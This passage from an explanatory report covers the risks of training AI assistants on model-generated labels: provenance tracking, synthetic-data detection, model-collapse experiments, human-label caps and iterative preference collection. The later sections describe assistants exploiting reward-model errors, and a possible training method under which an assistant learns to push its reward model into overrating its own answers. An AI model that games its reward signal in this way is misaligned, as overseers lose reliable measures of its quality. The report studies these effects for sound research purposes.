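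With these records, a developer can trace backwards from a faulty model to its possible sources, or forwards from a faulty source to everything that descends from it. In the invented example, a developer who finds a fault in the first judge can trace forwards to the 100,000 comparisons it labelled, then to the second judge, which learned from them, and then to the second judge's own labels. By the fourth judge, the search covers 400,000 labels. Many of these may be good, since most have nothing to do with contested ethical views and the bias may have faded. The developer still has to test the judges that the records identify.

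Tracing becomes harder when data pass between organisations. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that evaluates datasets for fine-tuning, reports that most new open datasets rework older ones. In *Tracing the Roots* (2026), Li, Shang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the ancestry of such datasets. They began with 83 prominent ones and gave language models the papers, blogs and other documentation about each. The models identified the earlier datasets each one had used, noted the supporting evidence, and then repeated the search for those earlier datasets. People reviewed the links in which the models had little confidence. The resulting map contains 430 datasets connected by 971 links.

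The map showed that one dataset, open-instruct-v1, had taken in the Self-Instruct data by more than one route. Its redundancy rate was 46%, counting only exact matches of instruction, input and output. Such repetition gives extra weight to errors in the repeated data, and Wang and colleagues found that errors were common in the sample they checked.

Li and colleagues also found that Caco-1.3M, a dataset for training models to reason, contained about 38% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark called Omni-Math. The dataset's makers had not explicitly included the benchmark, but they had used two other datasets that contained it. A model trained on Caco-1.3M might score well on Omni-Math simply because it had seen the problems before. Moral errors could spread in the same way, and they would be harder to recognise than copies of known test questions.

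A map like this relies on documented links between datasets, so it still works after someone has reworded or expanded the examples, when searching for matching text often fails. However, Li and colleagues could not recover sources that a dataset's makers had failed to report or had concealed. Their map also includes only datasets, not models, so two datasets with no common ancestor on the map could still contain answers from the same teacher model. To trace inherited traits, researchers would have to add models to the map.

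An earlier audit relied more heavily on human experts. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes how legal and AI experts guided a review of 44 collections of fine-tuning data, comprising 1,858 datasets. They traced the data from its original sources, which included web pages, human text and synthetic text, to the packages that developers download. They also released a tool for exploring the results and generating a summary card of each dataset's provenance. Chang and Zhu cite the audit as evidence that licences and records of how datasets derive from one another are often missing. According to Gomstyn and Jonker's IBM explainer, *What is model collapse?* (2024), the initiative has since extended its work to more than 4,000 datasets.

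Such audits can recover much of what people wrote down about a dataset, but they are much less likely to establish who labelled a particular example if the dataset's makers never recorded it.

### Detecting model-written data without records

A developer without adequate records can look for signs of machine authorship in the text itself. Developers usually use a classifier, a model trained on texts of known origin to estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a new one. Its usefulness depends on its error rates and on how much of the data people wrote.

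Suppose people wrote 10,000 of a dataset's 100,000 answers and machines wrote the rest. A classifier wrongly flags 5% of the human answers as machine-written and misses 10% of the machine-written ones (both rates are invented). If the developer deletes every flagged answer, 9,500 human answers and 9,000 machine-written ones remain, so the filtered dataset is only 51% human. If people had written half of the original answers, the same classifier would have left a dataset that was about 90% human.

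An error rate also applies only to text like the text used to measure it. A classifier that does well on long, unedited essays from one model may do much worse on short answers, human-edited text, or output from a newer model. Before relying on a published rate, a developer would need to test the classifier on examples of known origin from the developer's own data.

A watermark can provide stronger evidence, if the company behind the model added one. In a common design, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, with a new division at each step, and the model chooses favoured tokens slightly more often. Anyone with the key can count them. If half of the vocabulary is favoured, 200 tokens of unwatermarked text should contain about 100 favoured ones, and a count of 130 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 texts. The same proportion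 in a 20-token answer, 13 favoured tokens, is much weaker evidence, because a count at least that high would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

Watermarks may also leave traces in models that train on the text, since a student model learns the statistical habits of its examples. The trace in each answer may be faint, but the holder of the key can collect many answers. If the student chose favoured tokens 51% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance, 100,000 tokens would contain about 1,000 extra favoured tokens. That is more than six standard deviations above chance if the tokens are independent, but real text repeats itself, so a proper test would have to correct for repetition. Detecting the watermark would suggest that the student had learned from watermarked text, but would not identify the examples responsible. The training data could still be AI-generated if the test found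 no watermark, because many models don't add one and paraphrasing can weaken it.

Other tests look for traces of synthetic data in general. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) describes a method for detecting whether a model or other product was made with text from large language models. The researchers tested it on text generators, each trained on 5,000 articles. They built 50 reference generators from real data and 50 using synthetic data, trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and then tried the method on 100 other generators. In some experiments, they varied the proportion of synthetic data, which matters because most datasets used in practice are mixtures. Building 100 reference models is feasible when each learns from a few thousand articles, but would be extremely expensive for a large assistant.

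A developer may instead want to know whether one model descends from another. If the developer can inspect both models' weights, it can compare them, since a fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay close to the original's. This comparison would not detect a model that started from different weights but learned from the other model's answers. To detect that, the developer has to compare the models' behaviour, and similar behaviour is ambiguous because two unrelated models may have learned from the same web pages or the same third model.

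*Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) addresses a version of this problem for image generators by testing whether a suspect model was trained on images from a particular generator. Its comparison cases include models trained on real images and models trained on images from other generators. The models trained on other generators' images are especially important because a test that only recognised synthetic training data would wrongly trace many of them to the generator in question.

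All these methods look for traces in text, images or a model's behaviour. None can identify who made a single preference label, because a choice of answer A looks the same whether a person or a model made it. A large batch of labels from one source might show a recognisable pattern, but a developer that mixes labels from many sources and discards the labellers' names has probably lost that information for good. Keeping records from the start therefore matters more for preference data than for instruction data. Even then, a record that names a person may be wrong if that person secretly asked a model for the answer.

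### What dataset standards can express

If a developer keeps these records in its own format, other organisations cannot easily search them or combine them with their own records. Several groups have proposed common formats, which differ in how finely they can describe a dataset.

The industry consortium MLCommons (2026) added machine-readable provenance to version 1.1 of Croissant, its format for machine-learning datasets. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) lets developers attach provenance to a whole dataset, a file, a field or an individual value. In one example, a single entry attributes an entire field of labels to a piece of software. In another, a different person labelled each image, and the dataset records each labeller's identifier, gender and age. A developer could use the same method to name the labeller of each comparison and the author of each answer.

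However, Croissant only recommends this provenance information. The required fields include a name, description, licence, creator and publication date. The Open Data Institute (ODI) counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, but that count does not show how many of them identify their labellers. Hosting sites can generate Croissant metadata from existing documentation, but they cannot supply facts that the documentation lacks.

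The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium whose members include IBM, Pfizer and Walmart, developed the Data Provenance Standards. The original proposal had eight parts, on subjects such as a dataset's source, legal rights, privacy and intended use (Nicastro, 2023, *AI Transparency*). One part records the method used to produce the data, such as machine generation, and another identifies the datasets it was derived from. The alliance published version 1.0.0 in July 2024, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, and a committee at the standards organisation OASIS Open then took over the work. OASIS Open's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) presented a draft dated 7 May 2026 for public review until 12 June.

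According to OASIS Open, the committee aims to support tags for databases, tables and columns. Tags at these levels suit a company that wants to know whether it may legally use a dataset it has bought. They are less suitable for preference data in which people labelled some rows of a column and judge models labelled others. A developer could work around this by storing each labeller's work separately, but would then have to manage many more datasets.

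The System Package Data Exchange, or SPDX (2024), began as a way to list the components of software. Version 3.0.1 also covers AI models and datasets, along with their creators, provenance and licences. Describing models and data in one format could help developers trace lineage. The *Dataset* profile covers how someone prepared a dataset and how others can obtain it, and requires licence information. The categories in *DatasetType*, such as audio, image and graph, describe the form of the data, so a developer would have to record human or machine authorship elsewhere.

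| | Croissant 1.1 | Data Provenance Standards | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Describing machine-learning datasets | Tracking the origin and permitted use of data across industries | Listing the components of software and AI systems |
| Finest level in its stated scope | Individual value | Column | Part of a file |
| A different labeller for each example | Yes | By storing each labeller's data separately | Perhaps, by describing each example as part of a file |

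Croissant is the best fit for the record about eating meat, but using it would not by itself make two developers' records comparable. Its example of automated labelling uses free-text names for the software and the process. One developer might enter an exact model snapshot and the principle it applied, while another might write only "AI labelling". Developers would still have to agree on which details to record for AI feedback and what to call them.

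### The limits of a perfect record

Suppose the developer in the invented example has a complete and accurate record of the model version, principle and date for every comparison the first judge labelled. The developer still could not tell from these records that the judge chose "settled" answers 52% of the time when the standard was 50%, because provenance describes how a label was produced, not whether it is right.

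The records make the error easier to find, because the developer can group the labels by labeller and compare how often the judge and people prefer "settled" answers. Someone still has to think of making that comparison. A difference would not prove that the judge was wrong, since the people might have departed from the developer's standard instead. If the judge and the people shared the error, the comparison would show no difference.

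Once someone has noticed the error, a record can narrow down its possible sources, but it doesn't prove which one was responsible. Chang and Zhu could show that two of their training runs had used the same 182 items, and could match the outputs to 39 test items, but they had not measured how much any training item had affected any output. To find out whether the first judge's labels caused the second judge's bias, the developer would have to know which labels those were, retrain the second judge without them, and see whether the bias went away.

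## Limiting the share of model-generated data

A developer that knows which labels came from people can cap the share of model-generated data by setting a minimum share of human labels. The human labels are meant to keep pulling each new model back towards human judgment. How well this works depends partly on what the cap counts and whether the human labels are new or left over from earlier model generations. It also depends on the kind of error, because a human share large enough to control random errors can still leave a large bias.

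### What a cap could count

The rule "half of the training data must come from people" is too vague to apply as written, because a developer could count examples, tokens, labels or training weight. With any of these measures, the developer could satisfy the rule without giving people much influence.

| What the cap counts | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|
| Examples | Split long human conversations into many short examples |
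| Tokens | Add long human documents that have nothing to do with values |
| Labels | Have people label the easy pairs, or click to approve a judge model's choices |
| Training weight | Give human data a high weight early on, then finish training on model data |

The share of model-generated data can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by example or by token. Suppose people wrote half of a dataset's answers and a model wrote the rest, but the human answers average 50 tokens and the model's average 450. The human share is 50% by example but only 10% by token. If every token counts equally in training, the model's answers have nine times the influence of the human ones.

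Training weight, which combines how often an example appears with how much each appearance counts, comes closest to measuring influence. It is only an approximation, because a large batch of easy human comparisons may barely change an assistant trained with DPO.

Some AI feedback never enters a dataset. Lee and colleagues had a judge model score answers during training, which left no preference labels to count. A developer using this method could report that 100% of its labels came from humans even though a judge model supplied the entire reward.

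A cap on the whole dataset can also hide a gap in one part of it, as in *Constitutional AI*, where none of the human labels concerned harmlessness. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 comparisons in the invented example concern contested ethical views. People could label the other 95,000, making the human share 95%, while an AI judge labelled every comparison in which its bias could show. To be useful, a cap has to apply separately to each subject and each stage of training, and the developer has to decide in advance which subjects matter.

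### Replacing, accumulating and adding data

A developer also has to decide what to do with the data from earlier generations. Research on model collapse compares three arrangements:

- Under replacement, each generation trains only on the output of the model before it.
- Under accumulation, each generation trains on the original human data and on everything that models have produced since.
- With fresh human data, people contribute new examples or labels in every generation.

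Adding model-generated data to human data preserves the human data but shrinks its share of the dataset. If a developer starts with one batch of human labels and adds an equal batch of model labels each generation, the human share falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter. When the dataset reaches ten batches, the human share is 10% and the human labels are nine generations old. A fixed cap on the share of model labels would eventually rule out this approach unless people kept adding labels.

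### The collapse experiments

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known experiment and set the terms of the later dispute. It described a process in which models first lose the rare parts of their original data and later produce output with little variety or resemblance to that data. The simplest cause is sampling. If one answer in 1,000 expresses an unusual moral view, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A model trained only on a sample with no example would have no evidence that anyone held the view, and its successors could not recover the view from its output.

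Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on text from Wikipedia, had it write a continuation for every 64-token passage, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34.

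Perplexity rose over the generations when the researchers kept none of the original data. When they mixed in a random 10% of it in each generation, they saw "only minor degradation". People often cite this result as a reason to keep some human data, but the models without original data trained for five epochs (passes through the data), while those with 10% trained for ten. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the human data.

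Shumailov and colleagues generated the continuations with beam search, which probably made matters worse because it looks for highly probable text and so tends to leave out unusual wording. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that generation settings that reduce randomness remove rare cases from the next training set.

Shumailov and colleagues also proved that collapse is inevitable in some simple mathematical models, but the proofs assume pure replacement, so they do not apply to a developer that keeps its old data or collects more. The original article misprinted this assumption, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected it in *Author Correction*.

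*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2024) compared training with no real data, with a fixed set of real data, and with fresh real data in each generation. According to *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026), models degraded in the first two cases, and only fresh real data in each generation could prevent collapse.

### The dispute over accumulation

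In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues challenged the more pessimistic reading of these experiments. They argued that the damage comes from replacing real data with synthetic data, and that a model's error stays bounded if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data.

Suppose that each model estimates a single average from its data, and that every new batch contains some random error. If each batch replaces the earlier data, its error carries over in full, so the variance (the average squared error) grows without limit, as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. If the batches accumulate instead, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data, which reduces its effect on the variance to a hundredth. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Dey and Donoho (2024) put this constant in the title of a paper on avoiding model collapse.

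Other theoretical work supports this conclusion. Garg and colleagues cite several papers, including Kazdan and colleagues' *Collapse or Thrive* (2024), in which mixing real and synthetic data keeps the error bounded, but they note that these papers cover only low-dimensional problems. In his master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), Ott strengthened earlier proofs for linear regression and for fitting a bell curve. He found that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the developer retains old data.

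These findings seem to contradict Alemohammad and colleagues, who found that a fixed set of real data was not enough to avoid collapse. Much of the disagreement disappears once "avoiding collapse" is defined precisely. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating degradation, where quality levels off below that of the first generation, from preventing it, where later generations are at least as good as the first. If error grows to 1.64 times its original size and stops there, degradation has been mitigated but not prevented.

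In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues found that even one synthetic example in 1,000 can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Garg and colleagues note that the synthetic data came from a separate, fixed source, not from a model fitted in the previous round. The result therefore concerns steady contamination rather than a loop in which errors build on one another.

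Contamination of this kind can matter in theory but be negligible in practice. If one label in 1,000 came from a judge with a bias of 20 percentage points, the average label would shift by 0.02 percentage points. Collecting more data with the same mixture would never remove the shift, but few developers would care. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors stay bounded over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data can reduce them to zero, so their results can both be right.

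Neither answer shows what happens to a value error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues identified at least four phenomena in the literature on collapse: error that grows without limit, convergence on one or a few kinds of output, convergence on uniform output, and amplification of artefacts that earlier models introduced. They studied the growth of error, but an increasing preference for "settled" answers looks more like an amplified artefact.

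Stability is not a sign of accuracy either. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive generations of simple networks trained on generated data can stabilise on a structured dataset. The researchers reasonably see this as more hopeful than collapse. But a series of judges could also stabilise at choosing "settled" answers 70% of the time, whether or not that rate is accurate.

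### Testing different human shares

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) provide one of the few direct comparisons of different shares of human-written data over several generations. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on chest X-ray reports, had it write new ones, and repeated the process for four generations with 5,000 reports in each. Every generation started from the same pretrained model, so any decline came from the data rather than accumulated training.

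| Share of real reports | Perplexity on real reports after four generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.19 |
| 50% | 6.81 |
| 75% | 6.21 |

The reported 39-fold increase in perplexity without real data implies a starting value of about 5.4, so most of the benefit came from the first 25% of real reports, and each further quarter helped less. Results with no real data varied widely around their average (reported spread ±209), but the difference between some real data and none is very large.

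Other measures were less reassuring. With 25% real reports, the models' vocabulary shrank to 43 words, fewer than the 62 left with no real reports. He and colleagues give two different figures for the starting vocabulary, 6,025 and 3,611 words, so the size of the decline is uncertain. A developer that watched only perplexity would have judged a 25% share of real reports fairly safe.

Producing more synthetic reports did not make up for the missing human ones. When the researchers increased the number to 25,000 by the fourth generation, perplexity on real reports reached 346.6.

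In the same study, He and colleagues also measured bias in image generators trained on chest X-rays, 53% of which came from men. After four generations without real images, 69.5% of the generated X-rays appeared to be of men. With half real images, the figure was 52.6%, close to the original. Bias in the patients' ages, however, was slightly worse with 25% real images than with none, and improved only at higher shares.

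He and colleagues recommend requiring a minimum share of verified human-written data when developers retrain medical models, and suggest that 50% to 75% may be necessary. They say the right threshold probably varies with the task and the measure. They did not test any share between 0% and 25%, where the largest change occurred. Unlike a moral judgment, a radiology report can also be checked against a patient's actual condition.

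*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with up to 12 billion parameters remain stable with up to 20% synthetic data and deteriorate faster beyond 30%. Developers have reason to be wary of these thresholds because the paper misdescribes earlier work. It presents Shumailov and colleagues' work as a study of image generation, although that study's main experiment used a language model. It also puts the synthetic share of the feedback in *Constitutional AI* at about 20%, whereas Bai and colleagues' counts give 57%. Xie and Hu conclude more cautiously that the safe amount of synthetic data depends on the task.

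### The golden-ratio result

Garg and colleagues calculated the exact best share of human data for linear regression, a much simpler problem than training a language model. In their version, a model predicts a number from many features. It has more adjustable coefficients than examples, as large neural networks usually do, and it uses the smallest coefficients that fit the labels perfectly.

In each generation, every example receives a fresh human label, equal to the true value plus random error, and a synthetic label, equal to the previous model's prediction plus random error of the same size. The new model learns from a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the human label and 1 − w on the synthetic one.

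Let v be the variance that this process leaves in a model, measured against that of a model trained on one set of human labels. The variance in the next generation has three sources:

- The human labels contribute w².
- The new random error in the synthetic labels contributes (1 − w)².
- The previous model's own error contributes (1 − w)²v.

After many generations v stops changing, so v = w² + (1 − w)² + (1 − w)²v. Solving for v gives the noise factor:

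c(w) = (w² + (1 − w)²) / (w(2 − w)).

| Weight on human labels (w) | Noise factor c(w) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.333 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.618 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 |

The noise is lowest at a weight of about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Garg and colleagues credit Hengzhi He, Xu and Cheng (2025) with finding the same number for simpler, low-dimensional problems. Below a weight of one third, mixing in synthetic labels leaves more noise than using the fresh human labels alone.

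The best weight on human labels is below 1 because a developer that used only fresh labels would discard everything earlier people had contributed. The previous model's predictions preserve some of that information, and averaging independent human errors over several rounds cancels part of them. If the weight on human labels is too low, however, random error in the synthetic labels builds up faster than the averaging can remove it.

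If a developer can change the weight in each generation, the best sequence is 1, 0.667, 0.625, 0.619 and so on. It approaches the golden-ratio value so quickly that a fixed weight does almost as well.

Synthetic labels help only if the human labels are new. Garg and colleagues also analysed the case where a developer reuses the original human labels every time. The noise factor is then 1/(w(2 − w)), which is 1.33 at a weight of 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 1 only when the developer uses no synthetic labels. The old labels add no new information for the model's predictions to preserve, so the synthetic labels only add noise.

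In another variant, people label some examples and the previous model labels others. This is closer to an ordinary preference dataset, in which few comparisons have both a human label and a judge's label. The researchers found conditions under which no developer could prevent collapse in this variant. When they used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, the best weight was at least 0.5 in the cases they solved and approached 1 as the penalty became very strong.

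A more basic reason not to adopt 61.8% as a cap for preference data is that Garg and colleagues assume human labels are right on average and each model's predictions add only new random error. In their main case, the weight on human labels has no effect on the model's bias. Preference training also uses choices between answers rather than numbers with a true value, and the people choosing may disagree systematically. The calculation shows how human data limit random error, but it doesn't address a judge that has the same bias in every generation.

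### How the human share limits bias

A second calculation can address that problem in the example. Both the example and the formula are invented for illustration.

Let b(t) be the bias of the labels that train generation t, in percentage points above the 50% standard. A judge that learns from those labels has a bias of b(t) + d, where d is the bias added per generation. If people label a share h of the next dataset and have a bias of their own, bH, then

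b(t+1) = (1 − h)(b(t) + d) + h·bH.

The bias stops changing when b(t+1) equals b(t). Substituting b for both and solving gives

b = bH + d(1 − h)/h.

The table uses the example's figures, with d at 2 points and bH at zero, and starts from a dataset that people labelled entirely.

| Human share (h) | Label bias after 5 generations | After 10 generations | Eventual bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 20 points | Keeps growing |
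| 10% | 7.4 points | 11.7 points | 18 points |
| 25% | 4.6 points | 5.7 points | 6 points |
| 50% | 1.9 points | 2.0 points | 2 points |
| 75% | 0.7 points | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |

A human share of 10% prevents the bias from growing forever, but where people split evenly, 68% of labels would come to favour the "settled" answer. After five generations, the bias would be only about a quarter smaller than with no human labels. The judge would be 2 points further from the standard than the labels it learned from.

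The best human share therefore depends on whether the goal is to reduce random error or bias. In Garg and colleagues' main case, random error is lowest when synthetic labels get 38% of the weight. According to the formula for bias, every increase in the human share reduces bias as long as people are closer to the standard than the judge is.

Accumulation also works less well against bias than against noise, because bias does not average out. Suppose the developer keeps the original human labels, adds a batch from each new judge, and trains the next judge on everything. The first four judges have biases of 2, 3, 3.7 and 4.2 points. The tenth has a bias of 5.9 points, compared with 20 under replacement, but by the hundredth judge the bias is 10.4 points and still rising.

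If the formula holds, a developer can reverse the damage. If the label bias is 20 points and people begin to label half of each new dataset, the bias would fall to 11 points, then 6.5, then 4.3. Xie and Hu describe collapse as generally irreversible, but that description best fits a closed loop in which a model has lost part of the original data and nobody supplies it again.

This analysis rests on strong assumptions: d is constant, human and model labels have equal influence, and people and model judges label the same kinds of pairs. It also holds people's own bias fixed, although their preferences may shift as they use the models.

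The assumption about d may matter most. If judges multiply an existing bias instead of adding a fixed amount, a small human share may not stop the growth. Suppose each judge makes the bias of its training labels 1.5 times as large. With a human share of 25%, the label bias grows by a factor of 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, every generation. It shrinks only if the human share is above one third. A developer cannot know which pattern applies without measuring its own judges, so it cannot calculate the right cap from a formula alone.

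More human labels also cannot reduce the bias below the labellers' own. If the labellers favoured "settled" answers by 5 points, a human share of 50% would eventually leave a bias of 7 points, and a share of 100% would leave 5. A cap on model-generated data moves the training data towards the labellers' judgments, which may not match the developer's standard.

### Verification as an alternative to caps

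A weakness of caps is that they treat good and bad model-generated data alike. Lee and colleagues trained one assistant on AI labels and another on human labels. The first gave harmless answers more often, so a strict cap on AI feedback might have made it less harmless.

Where a developer can check answers independently, the check often matters more than who wrote them. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of mathematics problems correctly, and a checker accepts every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones. About 97% of the accepted solutions are then correct. Training on them could improve the next model even if no person wrote any of them. Developers can similarly filter model-written programs by running them against tests.

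This fits the research on collapse, because the checker supplies information the model did not have. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* counts a verifier that oversees the selection of synthetic data as new external information. It reports that no known closed loop without outside knowledge had completely prevented degradation.

No mechanical checker can determine whether an answer should treat the ethics of eating meat as settled. A developer can verify parts of the answer, such as a factual claim about animal suffering or a statement that most philosophers agree, and can test whether a model applies the same principle when the people in a scenario change places. But an answer could pass all these checks and still be too confident or not confident enough.

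The developer could ask another model to make the remaining judgment, but that model would also be acting as a judge, and its bias would pass into the selected data. If people made the judgment instead, they would be supplying the human labels that a cap is meant to protect.

He and colleagues tested how well an automatic filter works without a true verifier. They used a larger version of GPT-2 to measure how closely each synthetic report resembled the real ones, and kept the closest three quarters. They also favoured the most unusual real reports, so that rare findings would survive. With 25% real reports, this raised the final vocabulary from 43 words to 93. Perplexity on real reports hardly changed, falling from 8.19 to 8.09, whereas doubling the share of real reports reduced it to 6.81. Filtering made better use of human data but did not replace them, and real reports were still needed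 to select the synthetic ones.

A developer can therefore use more model-generated data in mathematics and programming, where tests catch many errors, and set a strict minimum human share only for questions that have no such test. This also reduces the amount of labeling people must do. To keep the human share at 50% across the invented dataset, people would have to label 50,000 comparisons in every generation, but only 2,500 if the rule covered just the 5,000 comparisons about contested ethical views.

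## Collecting new human preferences for each model generation

A developer could meet a minimum human share of 50% with human labels from several model generations ago. Those labels compare answers the assistant no longer writes, and the people who made them might choose differently today. Collecting new preferences for each generation addresses both problems. However, the new comparisons depend on what the assistant happens to write, and a change in the labels may be due to the people rather than the answers.

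### Why old labels lose value

Suppose the reward model in the invented example was trained on comparisons of short answers. Two generations later, the assistant answers a question about eating meat with several paragraphs that survey the arguments and end in a verdict. None of the old comparisons includes an answer like this, so the reward model's score for it is an extrapolation and may be badly wrong.

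These errors matter because training pushes the assistant towards answers with high scores. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes each score as an answer's true quality plus an error. Training cannot separate the two, so it moves the assistant towards both good answers and overrated ones.

The larger the scoring errors, the less of the top-scoring answer's lead over the average reflects better quality. Suppose quality and error both follow bell curves, and quality has a standard deviation of 1 point among candidate answers. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 80% of the lead reflects better quality. If their standard deviation is 2, as it might be for unfamiliar kinds of answer, only 20% does. When the candidates include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds, most of the highest scores go to unfamiliar answers.

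Researchers call the result over-optimisation. Gauthier and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), which showed that the reward model's score kept rising under further optimisation while the true quality of the answers fell. Rafailov and colleagues later extended the finding to methods such as DPO. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model delays the problem but also limits how much the assistant can improve. New labels on the assistant's current answers reduce the reward model's errors, which is why Christiano and colleagues (2017) kept collecting comparisons throughout training.

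### One collection round

Collecting preferences repeatedly became common in the first years of chat assistants. Gauthier and colleagues give three early examples of developers who periodically retrained the reward model on preferences about the current model's answers: Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant of 2022, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemini. A round of collection at the invented developer could have six steps.

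1. **Sample prompts.** Most should come from what users currently ask. Contested ethical questions need their own quota, because they make up only 5% of the data and a random sample of 2,000 prompts would contain about 100 of them.
2. **Draw answers from the new model.** Each pair should contain at least one. Taking the other from the previous assistant helps the reward model score old and new answers on the same scale. For contested questions, people should write some of the alternatives, in case both models share an error.
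3. **Recruit and instruct people.** The developer decides whose judgments count and gives them the same instructions as last time. If the instructions have to change, some people should label the same pairs under both versions, or the effect of the new wording will look like a change in preferences.
4. **Label.** The order of the answers should be random, and labellers should not know which model wrote which. A "no preference" option keeps people from inventing a choice.
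5. **Hold some labels back.** The developer sets aside a tenth of the prompts, with every comparison that uses them, so that no prompt appears in both training and testing.
6. **Retrain the reward model.** The developer first tests the old reward model on the held-back labels. If it predicted 72% of people's choices in the last round but only 60% in this one, its training data have probably gone stale. The developer then retrains it and repeats the test before using it to train the assistant.

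Recruiting the same people for every round is difficult. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) invited participants to five sessions over about two weeks. Of the 1,227 who passed every attention check, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. A developer that releases a model every few months would probably lose more participants. If a fifth of the first panel were vegetarian and a tenth of the second, preferences about the ethics of meat could shift even if nobody changed their mind. The developer can limit this by recruiting the same mix of people for each panel and comparing returning participants with new ones.

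### Alignment collapse in repeated rounds

New labels correct the reward model mainly on the kinds of answers people have just compared, but the assistant may meanwhile have started giving other kinds. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can lead to *alignment collapse*, in which an assistant keeps exploiting the reward model's errors even as the reward model receives new data.

When the reward model overrates a kind of answer, such as one that cites many philosophers without explaining their arguments, training leads the assistant to write more answers of that kind. People mark them down, and the reward model's score for them falls. By then, the assistant may have learned to write another overrated kind. Each correction comes one round late, and the comparisons never cover the next weakness.

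Gauthier and colleagues analyse this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The assistant moves first by producing answers, and the reward model responds by fitting the labels that people give them. A change in the assistant therefore affects both its reward under the current reward model and, through its new answers, the reward model itself. Standard training accounts for only the first effect.

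Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximation of the second part. It is easiest to see when people rate single answers instead of comparing pairs:

adjusted score = r − γ(r − U)s.

Here, r is the reward model's current score for an answer, and U is the answer's true value to people. The factor s, which is never negative, measures how strongly training on the answer would change its score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ is 0.5 and s is 1. An answer with a score of 8 but a true value of 5 gets an adjusted score of 6.5. An accurately rated answer with a score of 7 keeps that score, so training now favours it.

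A developer does not know U for an answer that nobody has rated, so the practical version of FPO uses the change in the reward model's score from its latest update. If an answer's score fell from 8 to 7, the method lowers the score further, on the assumption that 7 is still too high.

The exact theory is less reassuring than this simplified formula because it rewards the assistant for producing answers whose labels will raise the reward model's scores. According to the paper, these include answers that push the reward model towards overrating them. An assistant trained with perfect foresight might therefore learn to inflate its future scores. The simplified formula avoids this by accounting only for how an answer's score would move towards its true value.

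### How well the remedy worked

Gauthier and colleagues first tested FPO on an artificial problem with a known best answer. A small neural network acted as the reward model and trained on the 50 most recent samples, with five new samples added at each of 4,000 steps. Standard training approached the best answer and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. But this version of FPO used the true values, which real developers do not have.

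Two simpler changes also helped standard training. A larger reward model largely eliminated the collapse, which suggests that the small one could not fit the true values everywhere at once. Keeping every earlier sample brought standard training close to the best answer, but keeping only the latest 500 did not reliably help. Discarding old comparisons after every round may therefore make collapse more likely.

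The researchers also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for 500 steps. Another model then compared the resulting assistants on 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of wins, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the labeller's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| FPO using changes in the reward model's scores | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |

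Only the second row describes a method that a developer could use, and its advantage is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the preferences, selecting whichever answer it assigned a higher average probability per token, and no people took part at any stage. That probability is a poor substitute for a judgment about truth, and a worse one for a judgment about ethics. The comparison also left out the starting model, so it cannot show that standard training had made the assistant worse.

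There is good theoretical reason to expect new labels to lag behind the assistant, and the artificial problem shows that this can happen. How often it happens with human labellers and large reward models is unknown. In the meantime, shorter rounds are a sensible precaution because they give the assistant less time to change between corrections.

### Whether people's judgments change

All of these experiments assume that the true value of an answer stays fixed. Keswani and colleagues tested whether people's moral choices stay fixed. They showed participants pairs of hypothetical patients who needed a kidney and asked which patient should receive the only one available. The patients differed in eight respects, including number of dependent children, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six of these appeared twice in every session, with the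 order of the patients and their features shuffled.

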